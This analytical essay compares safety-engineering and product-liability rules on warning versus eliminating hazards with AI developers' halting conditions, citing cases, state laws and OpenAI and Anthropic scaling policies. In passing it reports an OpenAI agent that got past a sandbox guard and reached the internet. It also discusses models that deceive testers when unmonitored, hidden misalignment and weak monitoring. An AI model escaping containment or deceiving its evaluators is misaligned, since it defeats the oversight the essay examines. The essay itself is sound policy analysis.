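Manufacturers had to choose between removing a danger and warning people about it long before AI developers did. Safety engineers rank the ways to deal with a hazard and put warnings at or near the bottom. American product law now follows a similar order for product design, but it is much less likely to require a company to recall a product or stop selling it.

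### The order engineers follow

NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US institute that researches workplace safety, ranks five kinds of protection, with the most effective first:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by no longer using a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces it with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from workers, for example with barriers or ventilation.
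4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, rest breaks or limits on who may enter an area.
5. Protective equipment, such as a respirator, is something the worker wears.

Warnings have no level of their own, but like the bottom two levels, they depend on people doing the right thing every day. The top three levels work with little human involvement. If a hazardous chemical is removed from a building, for example, workers there don't have to remember to protect themselves from it.

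Elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process, but at the design stage they may be the simplest and cheapest. NIOSH says employers must still provide protective equipment, a lower-level control, while they develop better ones. By the same reasoning, a developer could use a warning to protect people during the weeks it needs to fix a model, but not as a reason to leave the model unfixed.

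ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machinery, has a shorter list. Standards Malaysia published the identical text as *Safety of machinery* (2012). Designers must first make the machine itself as safe as they can, then add guards, and only then inform users about the risks that remain. If moving parts could crush a hand, the designer might widen the gap so a hand fits safely or narrow it so no hand can get in. If neither is practicable, the designer adds a guard. Warning signs and the handbook cover any remaining risk, but they "shall not be a substitute" for the first two steps.

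The standard bases this order on experience. Safe design features tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. Designers must allow for carelessness, children, and operators under pressure to keep the machine running. They must also consider whether a guard gives people a reason to defeat it, for instance by slowing production. They cannot assume that a machine is safe because it has hurt nobody so far.

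In AI development, not training a dangerous model eliminates the hazard, a sandbox guards against it, and a published risk report informs users about it. The OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September got past a guard, and a better risk report would not have stopped it.

The engineering order is meant to reduce risk as far as practicable in a machine that somebody intends to build. Designers who follow it shouldn't rely on a warning when they could fix the machine, but the order doesn't by itself establish when they should abandon the machine.

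### The same order in European AI law

The European Union's AI Act applies this order to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems used in recruitment and some built into regulated products. Under *Article 9*, paragraph 5, a provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then, where appropriate, control the risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must give the organisations that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

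The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. If it is still unacceptable after all three steps, the provider cannot satisfy the paragraph by adding another notice, and the duty works much like a duty to withhold the system. But the article sets no figure for acceptable risk, and it covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce.

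No provider has to comply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these later dates in July 2026. Frontier models come under separate rules.

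### When a warning excused a bad design

American law once gave warnings much more weight. Its courts often rely on the Restatements, summaries of the law published by a private institute of judges, lawyers and professors. In 1965, section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts made sellers liable for products that were defective and unreasonably dangerous. But a note to the section, comment j, allowed a seller who gave a warning to assume that people would read and heed it. If the product was safe for anyone who followed the warning, it was not defective.

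Under that rule, a manufacturer could leave in place a danger it could have removed cheaply, as long as the label was good enough. The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, rejected that rule. Comment l to section 2 of its volume on products says a manufacturer must adopt a safer design if it reasonably can, instead of relying on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of the risk. Users may never see the warning, may not be paying attention, or may not care enough to obey it. If no safer design is reasonable, adequate warnings will normally be enough.

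In one of the Restatement's examples, a worker called Jeremy loses his balance while jumping onto the back step of a moving garbage truck. His foot slips into the compactor and the blade severs it. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. A warning can't stop someone from slipping, even if he has read it and intends to obey it, but a safety guard might have saved Jeremy's foot.

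### The tyre that exploded

The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) shows how the newer rule works when the injured person ignored a very good warning. Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was leaning over a 16-inch tyre while inflating it on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. He had seen the tyre's red and yellow label, which had a picture of a worker flying through the air and warnings never to put the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim or lean over it while inflating it.

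The mechanic did not know that the tyre and the rim were different sizes. Another 16-inch tyre had just come off the same rim, so he assumed the new one would fit. His co-worker testified that the workshop's tyre-mounting machine was broken, and nobody showed that the safety cage mentioned on the label was available.

Martinez and his family argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the ring of steel wire that holds a tyre to the rim. They did not argue that the warning was inadequate. Goodrich had made its bead from parallel wires with a splice that was prone to break if it settled into place last. A computer-wound bead made from a single thicker wire had no such weak point. Goodrich's own expert testified that on the wrong rim Goodrich's bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the computer-wound bead would hold until at least 130.

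Goodrich had plenty of time to change the design. In 1976, B.F. Goodrich, one of the two firms that later merged to form the company, tested a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, with the stated aim of producing evidence for lawsuits about broken beads. Goodyear began using a stronger, single-strand bead in some of its tyres in 1977, and General Tire used one in the same type of tyre as Martinez's in 1982. Goodrich made Martinez's tyre in 1990 and started using the stronger bead in another type of light truck tyre the following year.

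The jury found the tyre defective and set the family's compensation at $5.5 million, which the trial court reduced by $1.4 million because two other companies had settled. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the compensation by five votes to four. The majority held that a jury should weigh the warning along with the alternative design and other factors, and that a good label did not automatically free the manufacturer from liability.

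Justice Nathan Hecht, dissenting, agreed that comment j was wrong and comment l "about right". He thought the majority had applied comment l badly, because the label left so little risk. Only one other person had ever claimed an injury from a mismatched tyre with such a label, although companies had made thousands of them. The stronger bead would still explode if a mechanic kept pumping. Hecht also argued that careful customers pay for careless ones when manufacturers pass on the cost of these awards.

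The label did not prevent the injury, even though conditions favored a warning. Martinez was an experienced mechanic and could have avoided the injury by standing to one side. But he did not know that the warning about 16.5-inch rims applied to the rim in front of him, and the label could not correct that mistake. The stronger bead would have protected him despite it.

The justices disagreed about how much risk remained after a good warning. A developer's public warning about losing control of its models would leave nearly all of the risk in place, because the public cannot avoid the danger as Martinez and the residents in Scanlon's waste-removal case could.

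Even so, the rule in this case is narrower than a duty to stop. Under Texas law, the family had to show that a safer design was possible without destroying the tyre's usefulness. Courts usually compare a dangerous product with a safer version of it rather than with no product at all. The Restatement leaves room for exceptions for very dangerous products with very little value, such as an exploding cigar, but a frontier model is more useful than that.

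A developer could therefore argue that nobody yet knows how to build a safer model that is equally capable. If true, that would be a serious defence. It would be much weaker if another six weeks of work could make the model safer. The pause would then be part of the burden of adopting a better design, and the developer would have to explain why avoiding the delay was worth the extra risk.

### Duties that follow from creating a risk

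The broader test in negligence law is whether someone took reasonable care. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) starts from a case much like that of the driver who only sounds the horn. Under American law, the driver must use reasonable care to avoid hitting the pedestrian, while a bystander on the corner has no duty to act.

Abraham and Kendrick think the usual legal explanation of the difference, that the driver acts and the bystander merely fails to act, is confused because the driver's mistake could equally be called a failure to brake. A landlord who must take precautions against foreseeable robberies of tenants is doing much the same thing as a careful driver, yet lawyers put the landlord's duty in a special category. If Abraham and Kendrick are right, calling a continued training run "inaction" would not help a developer legally.

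The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d.) (Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm) § 39* applies to people whose conduct has created a continuing risk of physical harm of a kind characteristic of that conduct. They must use reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm, even if the original conduct was blameless. For example, a driver whose car stalls in the middle of the road through no fault of their own must still take reasonable care to protect oncoming traffic.

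A warning triangle may be enough if a car won't move, but it is hardly enough if the driver could easily roll the car onto the verge. Under Section 39, a warning is only one of the things a careful person might have to do, though halting doesn't rank above warning in every case.

### From a duty to warn to a duty to protect

The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) concerns a danger posed by a third party. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help have him committed. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned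 Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

In 1974, the court held that therapists must give a warning when one is essential to avert a danger from a patient. Psychiatrists objected that they were bad at predicting violence and that patients would not speak openly without confidentiality, and the court agreed to rehear the case. In 1976, it replaced the duty to warn with a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

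The change matters because a warning can inflame a dangerous situation, and a therapist may protect the victim better by getting the patient into hospital (Weinstock, Vari and colleagues, 2006, *Back to the Past in California*). Under a duty to protect, the therapist has to consider which measure would work.

The second ruling did not require therapists to always do more than warn, though. A statute gave the therapists immunity for failing to have Poddar confined, so the claim that could go forward was for failing to warn. The court also said that a mistaken warning harms a patient much less than a mistaken confinement, and it called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.

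California courts later moved back towards a strict duty to warn. Weinstock and colleagues describe two rulings from 2004. In one, a therapist had urged a patient's father to take the patient to hospital and had argued against discharging him, but the hospital released the patient and he killed a man the next day. An appeal court held that the therapist could be liable for not warning the victim or the police, even though he had tried to have the patient kept in hospital.

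The legislature corrected this in 2006. Under the current law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. The therapist can also choose another reasonable form of protection instead.

This leniency suits therapists because they did not create the danger, owe their patients confidentiality, and usually need other people's cooperation to confine anyone. None of these reasons applies to a developer deciding whether to stop its own training run.

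### The leather-spray judgment

In a criminal judgment of July 1990, Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with people who did control the danger. From late 1980, a company received reports that customers had developed breathing difficulties, fever and, in some cases, fluid in the lungs after using its leather sprays. At a special meeting on 12 May 1981, the company's chief chemist told its managing directors that tests had found nothing toxic. The directors decided to keep investigating, to improve the warnings on the cans, and to consider a recall only if the investigation proved that the product was at fault.

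More customers fell ill. The court largely upheld the directors' convictions for causing bodily harm, because they had failed to order a recall of the cans already in shops when the directors met and had continued to sell more afterwards. It held that the directors had a duty to prevent the harm the product might do because their company had put it into circulation and it was dangerous.

Two of the directors' possible excuses resemble arguments that AI developers might make. One was scientific uncertainty, since nobody ever identified the substance that made people ill. The court found it enough that the sprays had caused the illnesses and that other explanations could be ruled out. Some German legal scholars have criticised this part of the judgment, and it would be harder to apply to a harm that has not happened yet. But the directors had dozens of customer reports by then, and waiting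 for a complete explanation exposed more people to the same danger.

The other excuse was that one director's vote could not have changed the outcome. The court rejected it because otherwise each director could have escaped responsibility by pointing to the others. But the directors were colleagues who made a decision together, so the ruling does not settle whether one company must halt when its competitors will not.

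### Why American law rarely demands a recall

An American court might well have treated the cans already in shops differently. Under section 11 of the Restatement (Third) on products, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically required the recall or the seller had voluntarily started one, and only if the seller then failed to carry it out with reasonable care. Judges have generally not imposed a wider duty. Section 10, by contrast, can require a seller to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale, even when the law does not require a recall.

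There are good reasons for this. Recalls are expensive, and manufacturers constantly improve their products. If every safer model created a duty to take back the older ones, companies would have less reason to make safer models. A jury sees one injured person and may know little about the many customers who rely on the product, whereas a government agency can look at the whole market before it orders a recall. And under section 11, the seller still has to pay for injuries caused by a product that was defective when it was sold.

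The argument from expense is weaker for an AI model that runs on the developer's own computers. The developer doesn't have to trace millions of owners or pay for return postage, although customers who have built their work around the model could still lose a great deal. The argument for leaving the decision to an agency is stronger, but it depends on an agency having the power and knowledge to decide.

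In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered whether a company could avoid liability by not selling a product. Karen Bartlett had taken sulindac, a generic painkiller, and suffered a rare reaction that destroyed the skin on more than half her body. A jury awarded her about $21 million under New Hampshire law. But federal law barred Mutual, the manufacturer, from changing the drug's composition or label.

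An appeal court had found no conflict between the two sets of rules, because Mutual could have obeyed both by taking sulindac off the market. The Supreme Court rejected this "stop-selling" argument by five votes to four. Federal law overrides state law when a company cannot obey both, and Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that this principle would be almost meaningless if leaving the market always counted as a way to obey. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that a state could legitimately require a manufacturer to choose between leaving the market and compensating the people its drug injured.

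The majority also had a practical point, because federal regulators had approved sulindac for sale, and a state jury that effectively banned it would take it away from patients everywhere in the state. But the decision was about whether federal or state law prevails, and it doesn't show that asking a company to stop selling a product is unreasonable. An AI developer could rely on the decision only if federal law stopped it, as it stopped Mutual, from making its product safer or improving its warnings.

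### A sleeper that needed more than a warning

Companies sometimes move from warning to halting under pressure. Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, in 2009. On 5 April 2019, the company and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told parents to stop using it once a baby was three months old or could roll over. The commission knew of ten deaths since 2015 in which babies three months or older rolled over while not strapped in.

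Three days later, the magazine *Consumer Reports* linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths, including some of babies younger than three months. The American Academy of Pediatrics called for a recall the next day. On 12 April, one week after the warning, Fisher-Price recalled all of the roughly 4.7 million sleepers it had sold.

The warning required exhausted parents to notice when their baby became able to roll over, which they might discover only when it happened in the sleeper. It also would not have helped parents of the younger babies who had died. Taking the sleeper away protected both older and younger babies.

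But the recall also depended on people hearing about it and acting. In January 2023, the commission said it now knew of about 100 deaths. Most of the newly reported deaths had happened before the recall, but at least eight had happened after it. A recall of a physical product is partly a warning, since the owner still has to stop using it.

### A chatbot company that stopped relying on disclaimers

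Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, had long displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Character.AI then announced a revised disclaimer, an alert for users who had spent an hour on the service, and stronger filters for minors.

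A disclaimer corrects a false belief, but a false belief may not have been the main problem. A teenager can know that a chatbot is not a person and still become dependent on it. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to go ahead, including claims that the app's design was defective. The judge treated the app as a product for those claims, which brought them close to the rule in the tyre case. Other families sued later that year.

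On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories, and adults could keep chatting. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so it gave up a fairly small part of its business.

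The ban works only if the company can tell who is under 18, and it introduced age checks for that purpose. A teenager who gets past them still has to rely on the disclaimer. But the ban protects the minors the company does identify, without their having to judge when a conversation has become harmful.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury decided in those cases whether the disclaimers had been enough. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month.

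## Rules that say when an AI developer must stop

Courts usually apply product law after a product has hurt somebody. Legislators and AI companies have also tried to decide in advance when a developer must stop. They write halting conditions, which are test results or events that trigger this requirement under a law or company policy.

American state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to disclose dangers but let them decide whether to stop. Two earlier bills would have gone further, and a European code does.

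| Rule | Status | Duty to hold a model back |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | If release or wider use would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None of its own, but developers must follow the frameworks they publish |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Amended before taking effect | If release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
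| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None of its own |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | None of its own, but adds yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | If the developer cannot judge the risks acceptable |

### How two states gave up the duty to hold back

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill defined critical harms to include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage and mass casualties from biological weapons. Before training began, a developer would have had to be able to shut the model down completely and to state in writing when it would do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false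 sense of security.

A year later he signed SB 53. Under this law, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what safeguards it applies. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The developer chooses how strict its framework is but must then follow it, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law therefore requires a developer to stop training only if its framework promises to stop under some condition and that condition is met.

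This gives developers a reason to keep their strictest promises out of the legal document. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar role to Anthropic's compliance framework. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company explained that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond the legal requirements.

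A company may have an innocent reason for keeping two documents. If it risks a fine for every missed detail in one, it will write that one cautiously, and it may be willing to promise more in the other, where it can experiment. But the cautious document is then the one the state can most easily enforce.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, prohibited deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that followed California's law and removed the prohibition. From January, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

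The prohibition had its own weakness, since the developer would have been the first to judge what was unreasonable. But a court could have enforced it against a developer that accurately described a grave danger and released the model anyway, even though that developer would have complied with a disclosure law.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could catch a company that ignores its own halting condition or describes safeguards it does not have. But an auditor can't check whether a company follows a halting condition it never wrote.

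### Europe's rule on acceptable risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

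This goes further than SB 1047's prohibition, which allowed training to continue. But the developer still defines "acceptable", and has to set out tiers of risk in advance and leave a safety margin. OpenAI's framework does this for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

The AI Act also gives the European Commission some power to challenge a developer's judgment. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

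### What an American government would have to prove

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He had favoured it in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He now wanted regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Independent testers would examine large models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

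An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a design meets safety standards before the plane carries passengers, and the aviation agency can withhold approval without proving that the plane would crash.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Mowshowitz described it as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Calvin thought some of its wording was meant to stop states from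 blocking dangerous releases. Anthropic said the passage on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Suppose testers find that a new model deceives them when it detects no monitoring, but they cannot predict what harm would follow or when. Under aviation-style rules, the developer would have to explain the result before releasing the model. The government would probably lose in court under the leaked draft because it could not show that a catastrophe was imminent.

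The draft's high standard serves Amodei's aim of preventing political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has clashed with the Department of War and has reason to fear an administration that could ban its products at will. But the draft combines two protections that Congress could separate, since a judge can throw out a politically motivated ban without requiring proof that disaster is close.

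In November, Amodei outlined legislation that included risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside companies. It also included "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI building ever better AI largely by itself, and slower frontier AI development overall. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company before any release, so a law against it would have to restrict training and internal use, which the June proposal for blocking releases did not do.

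### How a test result becomes a halt

Until such a law exists, the most specific halting conditions are in the companies' own policies. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August shows the usual steps:

1. **Threshold.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a level of capability that calls for action. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.
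2. **Evaluation.** Staff test the model against the threshold. For Astra, preliminary evidence was enough to set off the next step.
3. **Required safeguard.** Work that lacks the safeguards required at that level has to wait, as some of OpenAI's did.
4. **Decision.** The company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the safeguards are good enough for work to resume.
5. **Exception.** The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements in some circumstances.

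The halt in this procedure is temporary by design. It lasts until the safeguards catch up with the capability.

OpenAI may make an exception and lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. When OpenAI adopted this clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model that presented a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised to release nothing above "medium risk".

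The conditions keep OpenAI from simply copying the least careful company. But OpenAI decides whether they are met, and "does not add much to the risk" is an easy test to pass once a similar model is available. If two developers had such a clause, each could cite the other's release to justify weakening its own safeguards slightly. One could stay slightly more careful than the other while both became steadily less careful.

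### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what anyone else did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, kept the pledge but loosened the testing around it. Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a duty to argue that its models were far enough from the thresholds, and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now trigger more evaluation, rather than automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic also disclosed some minor lapses, such as finishing one round of tests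 three days late and running others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next security standard had to withstand. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the standard for the first time. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, which does not require stealing the model. That may be right, but a company that revises a requirement just before having to meet it cannot expect outsiders to take its reason on trust.

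By February 2026 the thresholds were becoming hard to apply. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the unconditional pledge to pause. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

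The current version, 3.4, commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
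- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. In that situation, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing", and since April the policy has stated explicitly that the company is free to pause when no rule requires it. Anthropic did so in September and November, when no commitment to delay required it to.

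The only fixed consequence of crossing the threshold is a disclosure requirement. If the public version of a risk report on a highly capable model leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version and let them comment publicly. In 2023, by contrast, the automatic response to a missing safeguard was a pause.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

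Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research met if it determines either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or that AI progress has become dramatically faster for reasons that probably include automation. "Dramatically" means both twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81, because it contains two normal years of progress.

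In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that models do not cross this threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI systems doing research made up the whole loss, AI would have doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the existing trend would then probably continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect acceleration. The change also shows that the company can alter when the threshold applies by revising its definitions.

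Anthropic applied the definition in a risk report in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

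METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have little chance of settling the question themselves, because METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted this evidence to avoid helping other developers speed up.

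With an estimate this close to the threshold, whether a rule applies depends on where it places the burden of proof. If 1.97 is an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure), there is about a 44% chance that the true value is above 2. A rule that applies once the company determines that it has passed 2 would not apply yet, but one that applies unless the company is 95% sure it has not passed 2 would have taken effect at an estimate of about 1.67.

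OpenAI applied the more cautious kind of rule in August, when it slowed down because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The second version of Anthropic's policy also leaned toward caution, requiring an argument that models were well short of the threshold. For the current version's rule to apply, Anthropic has to determine that a model is past the threshold.

### Low risk on weak evidence

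In October, METR had examined another part of the August risk report, on misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if such misalignment existed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld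 from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

A developer can reasonably rely on METR's verdict to continue with the models METR assessed. The verdict gives much less support for building the next model, because the main reason for confidence is a limitation that developers are working to remove. Anthropic cautions in its own report that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A rule that requires halting when a model is misaligned would also have to rely on tests that METR suspects could miss the problem, so the rule might never take effect when it should.

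Better auditors would not be enough to fix this, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. She worries that plans for outsiders to "verify" safety claims are premature because companies do not make claims precise enough to check.

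### Who can change the rule

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish any new version no later than the day it takes effect, so its rules would allow it to replace a halting condition on the day that condition would have applied.

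There are some checks on this. Staff can report violations anonymously, the trust can demand an external review of a risk report, and roughly once a year an outside firm examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. California's law does not prevent late changes either, but a developer that materially alters its legal framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

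OpenAI is also rewriting its rules, and wrote in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The revision could well be stricter, since OpenAI began it after its models had broken out of a test. But a company that can revise its own rules after a scare can usually also loosen them under competition.

### Whether written conditions help

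A company that sets a condition for stopping in advance does so before it knows which product it will have to delay or how close its rivals will be. Without such a condition, people who have just spent heavily on the model decide whether a test result is alarming enough to justify stopping.

A written condition also lets people see when a developer backs away from it. Anthropic put its commitment to stop in writing in 2023, so Calvin could accuse the company of abandoning it.

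Events in 2026 modestly support this argument. OpenAI's summer pause followed partly from a threshold it had published more than a year earlier. But it is the only one of that year's five halts that either company publicly tied to such a threshold.

Critics fear that developers will treat everything short of a threshold as permitted. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to dangers that somebody has named and can measure. OpenAI could release a model that is dangerous in an unlisted way and still fully comply. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the framework generally does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so even where a threshold applies, the framework is "not much of a commitment" in practice.

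A rule that requires a developer to stop at a certain point doesn't imply permission to continue until then. A driver under the speed limit must still brake for a pedestrian. Similarly, under American negligence law, obeying a safety statute counts in a defendant's favour but doesn't prove that they took reasonable care. Within a company, though, the easiest way to answer a worried engineer is to say that the model passed its test. The danger of false reassurance is greatest when the company sets the threshold, runs the test and announces the result.

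Companies object that fixed conditions go out of date. Anthropic found that listing the exact safeguards for future models was "overly rigid", and several of its early tests stopped being informative within two years. But a condition can leave the choice of tests open and require development to stop unless the developer convinces a named outside body that the risk is acceptable, using the best evidence available at the time. The developer would then still bear the burden of proof as the methods change.

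A developer could adopt part of this without waiting for a law by promising that any change loosening its halting conditions will take effect only 90 days after publication. The promise would be easy to keep in a quiet period. When a model was close to a threshold and a rival was about to release, the company would still have to follow the rule it had written earlier.

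## Whether public warnings make risky development look acceptable

A company that keeps building risky AI can answer a worried public by saying that it has been open about the dangers. That openness may make the continued work look acceptable. A company might warn the public for this reason, but an honest warning can have the same effect.

Laundering can happen in three ways, and each would leave its own evidence:

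- The people who give the warning feel freer to carry on. If so, they should take more risks than comparable people who said nothing.
- The audience trusts them more. People who hear a developer's warning should then believe its other claims more readily, or want fewer restrictions on it, than people who hear the same warning from someone else.
- Institutions treat disclosure as compliance. Regulators, courts or investors should then accept a published warning where they would otherwise have made the company reduce the danger.

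### An experiment with jars of coins

The closest experimental evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). It examines what happens when advisers who gain from giving bad advice must disclose that conflict of interest.

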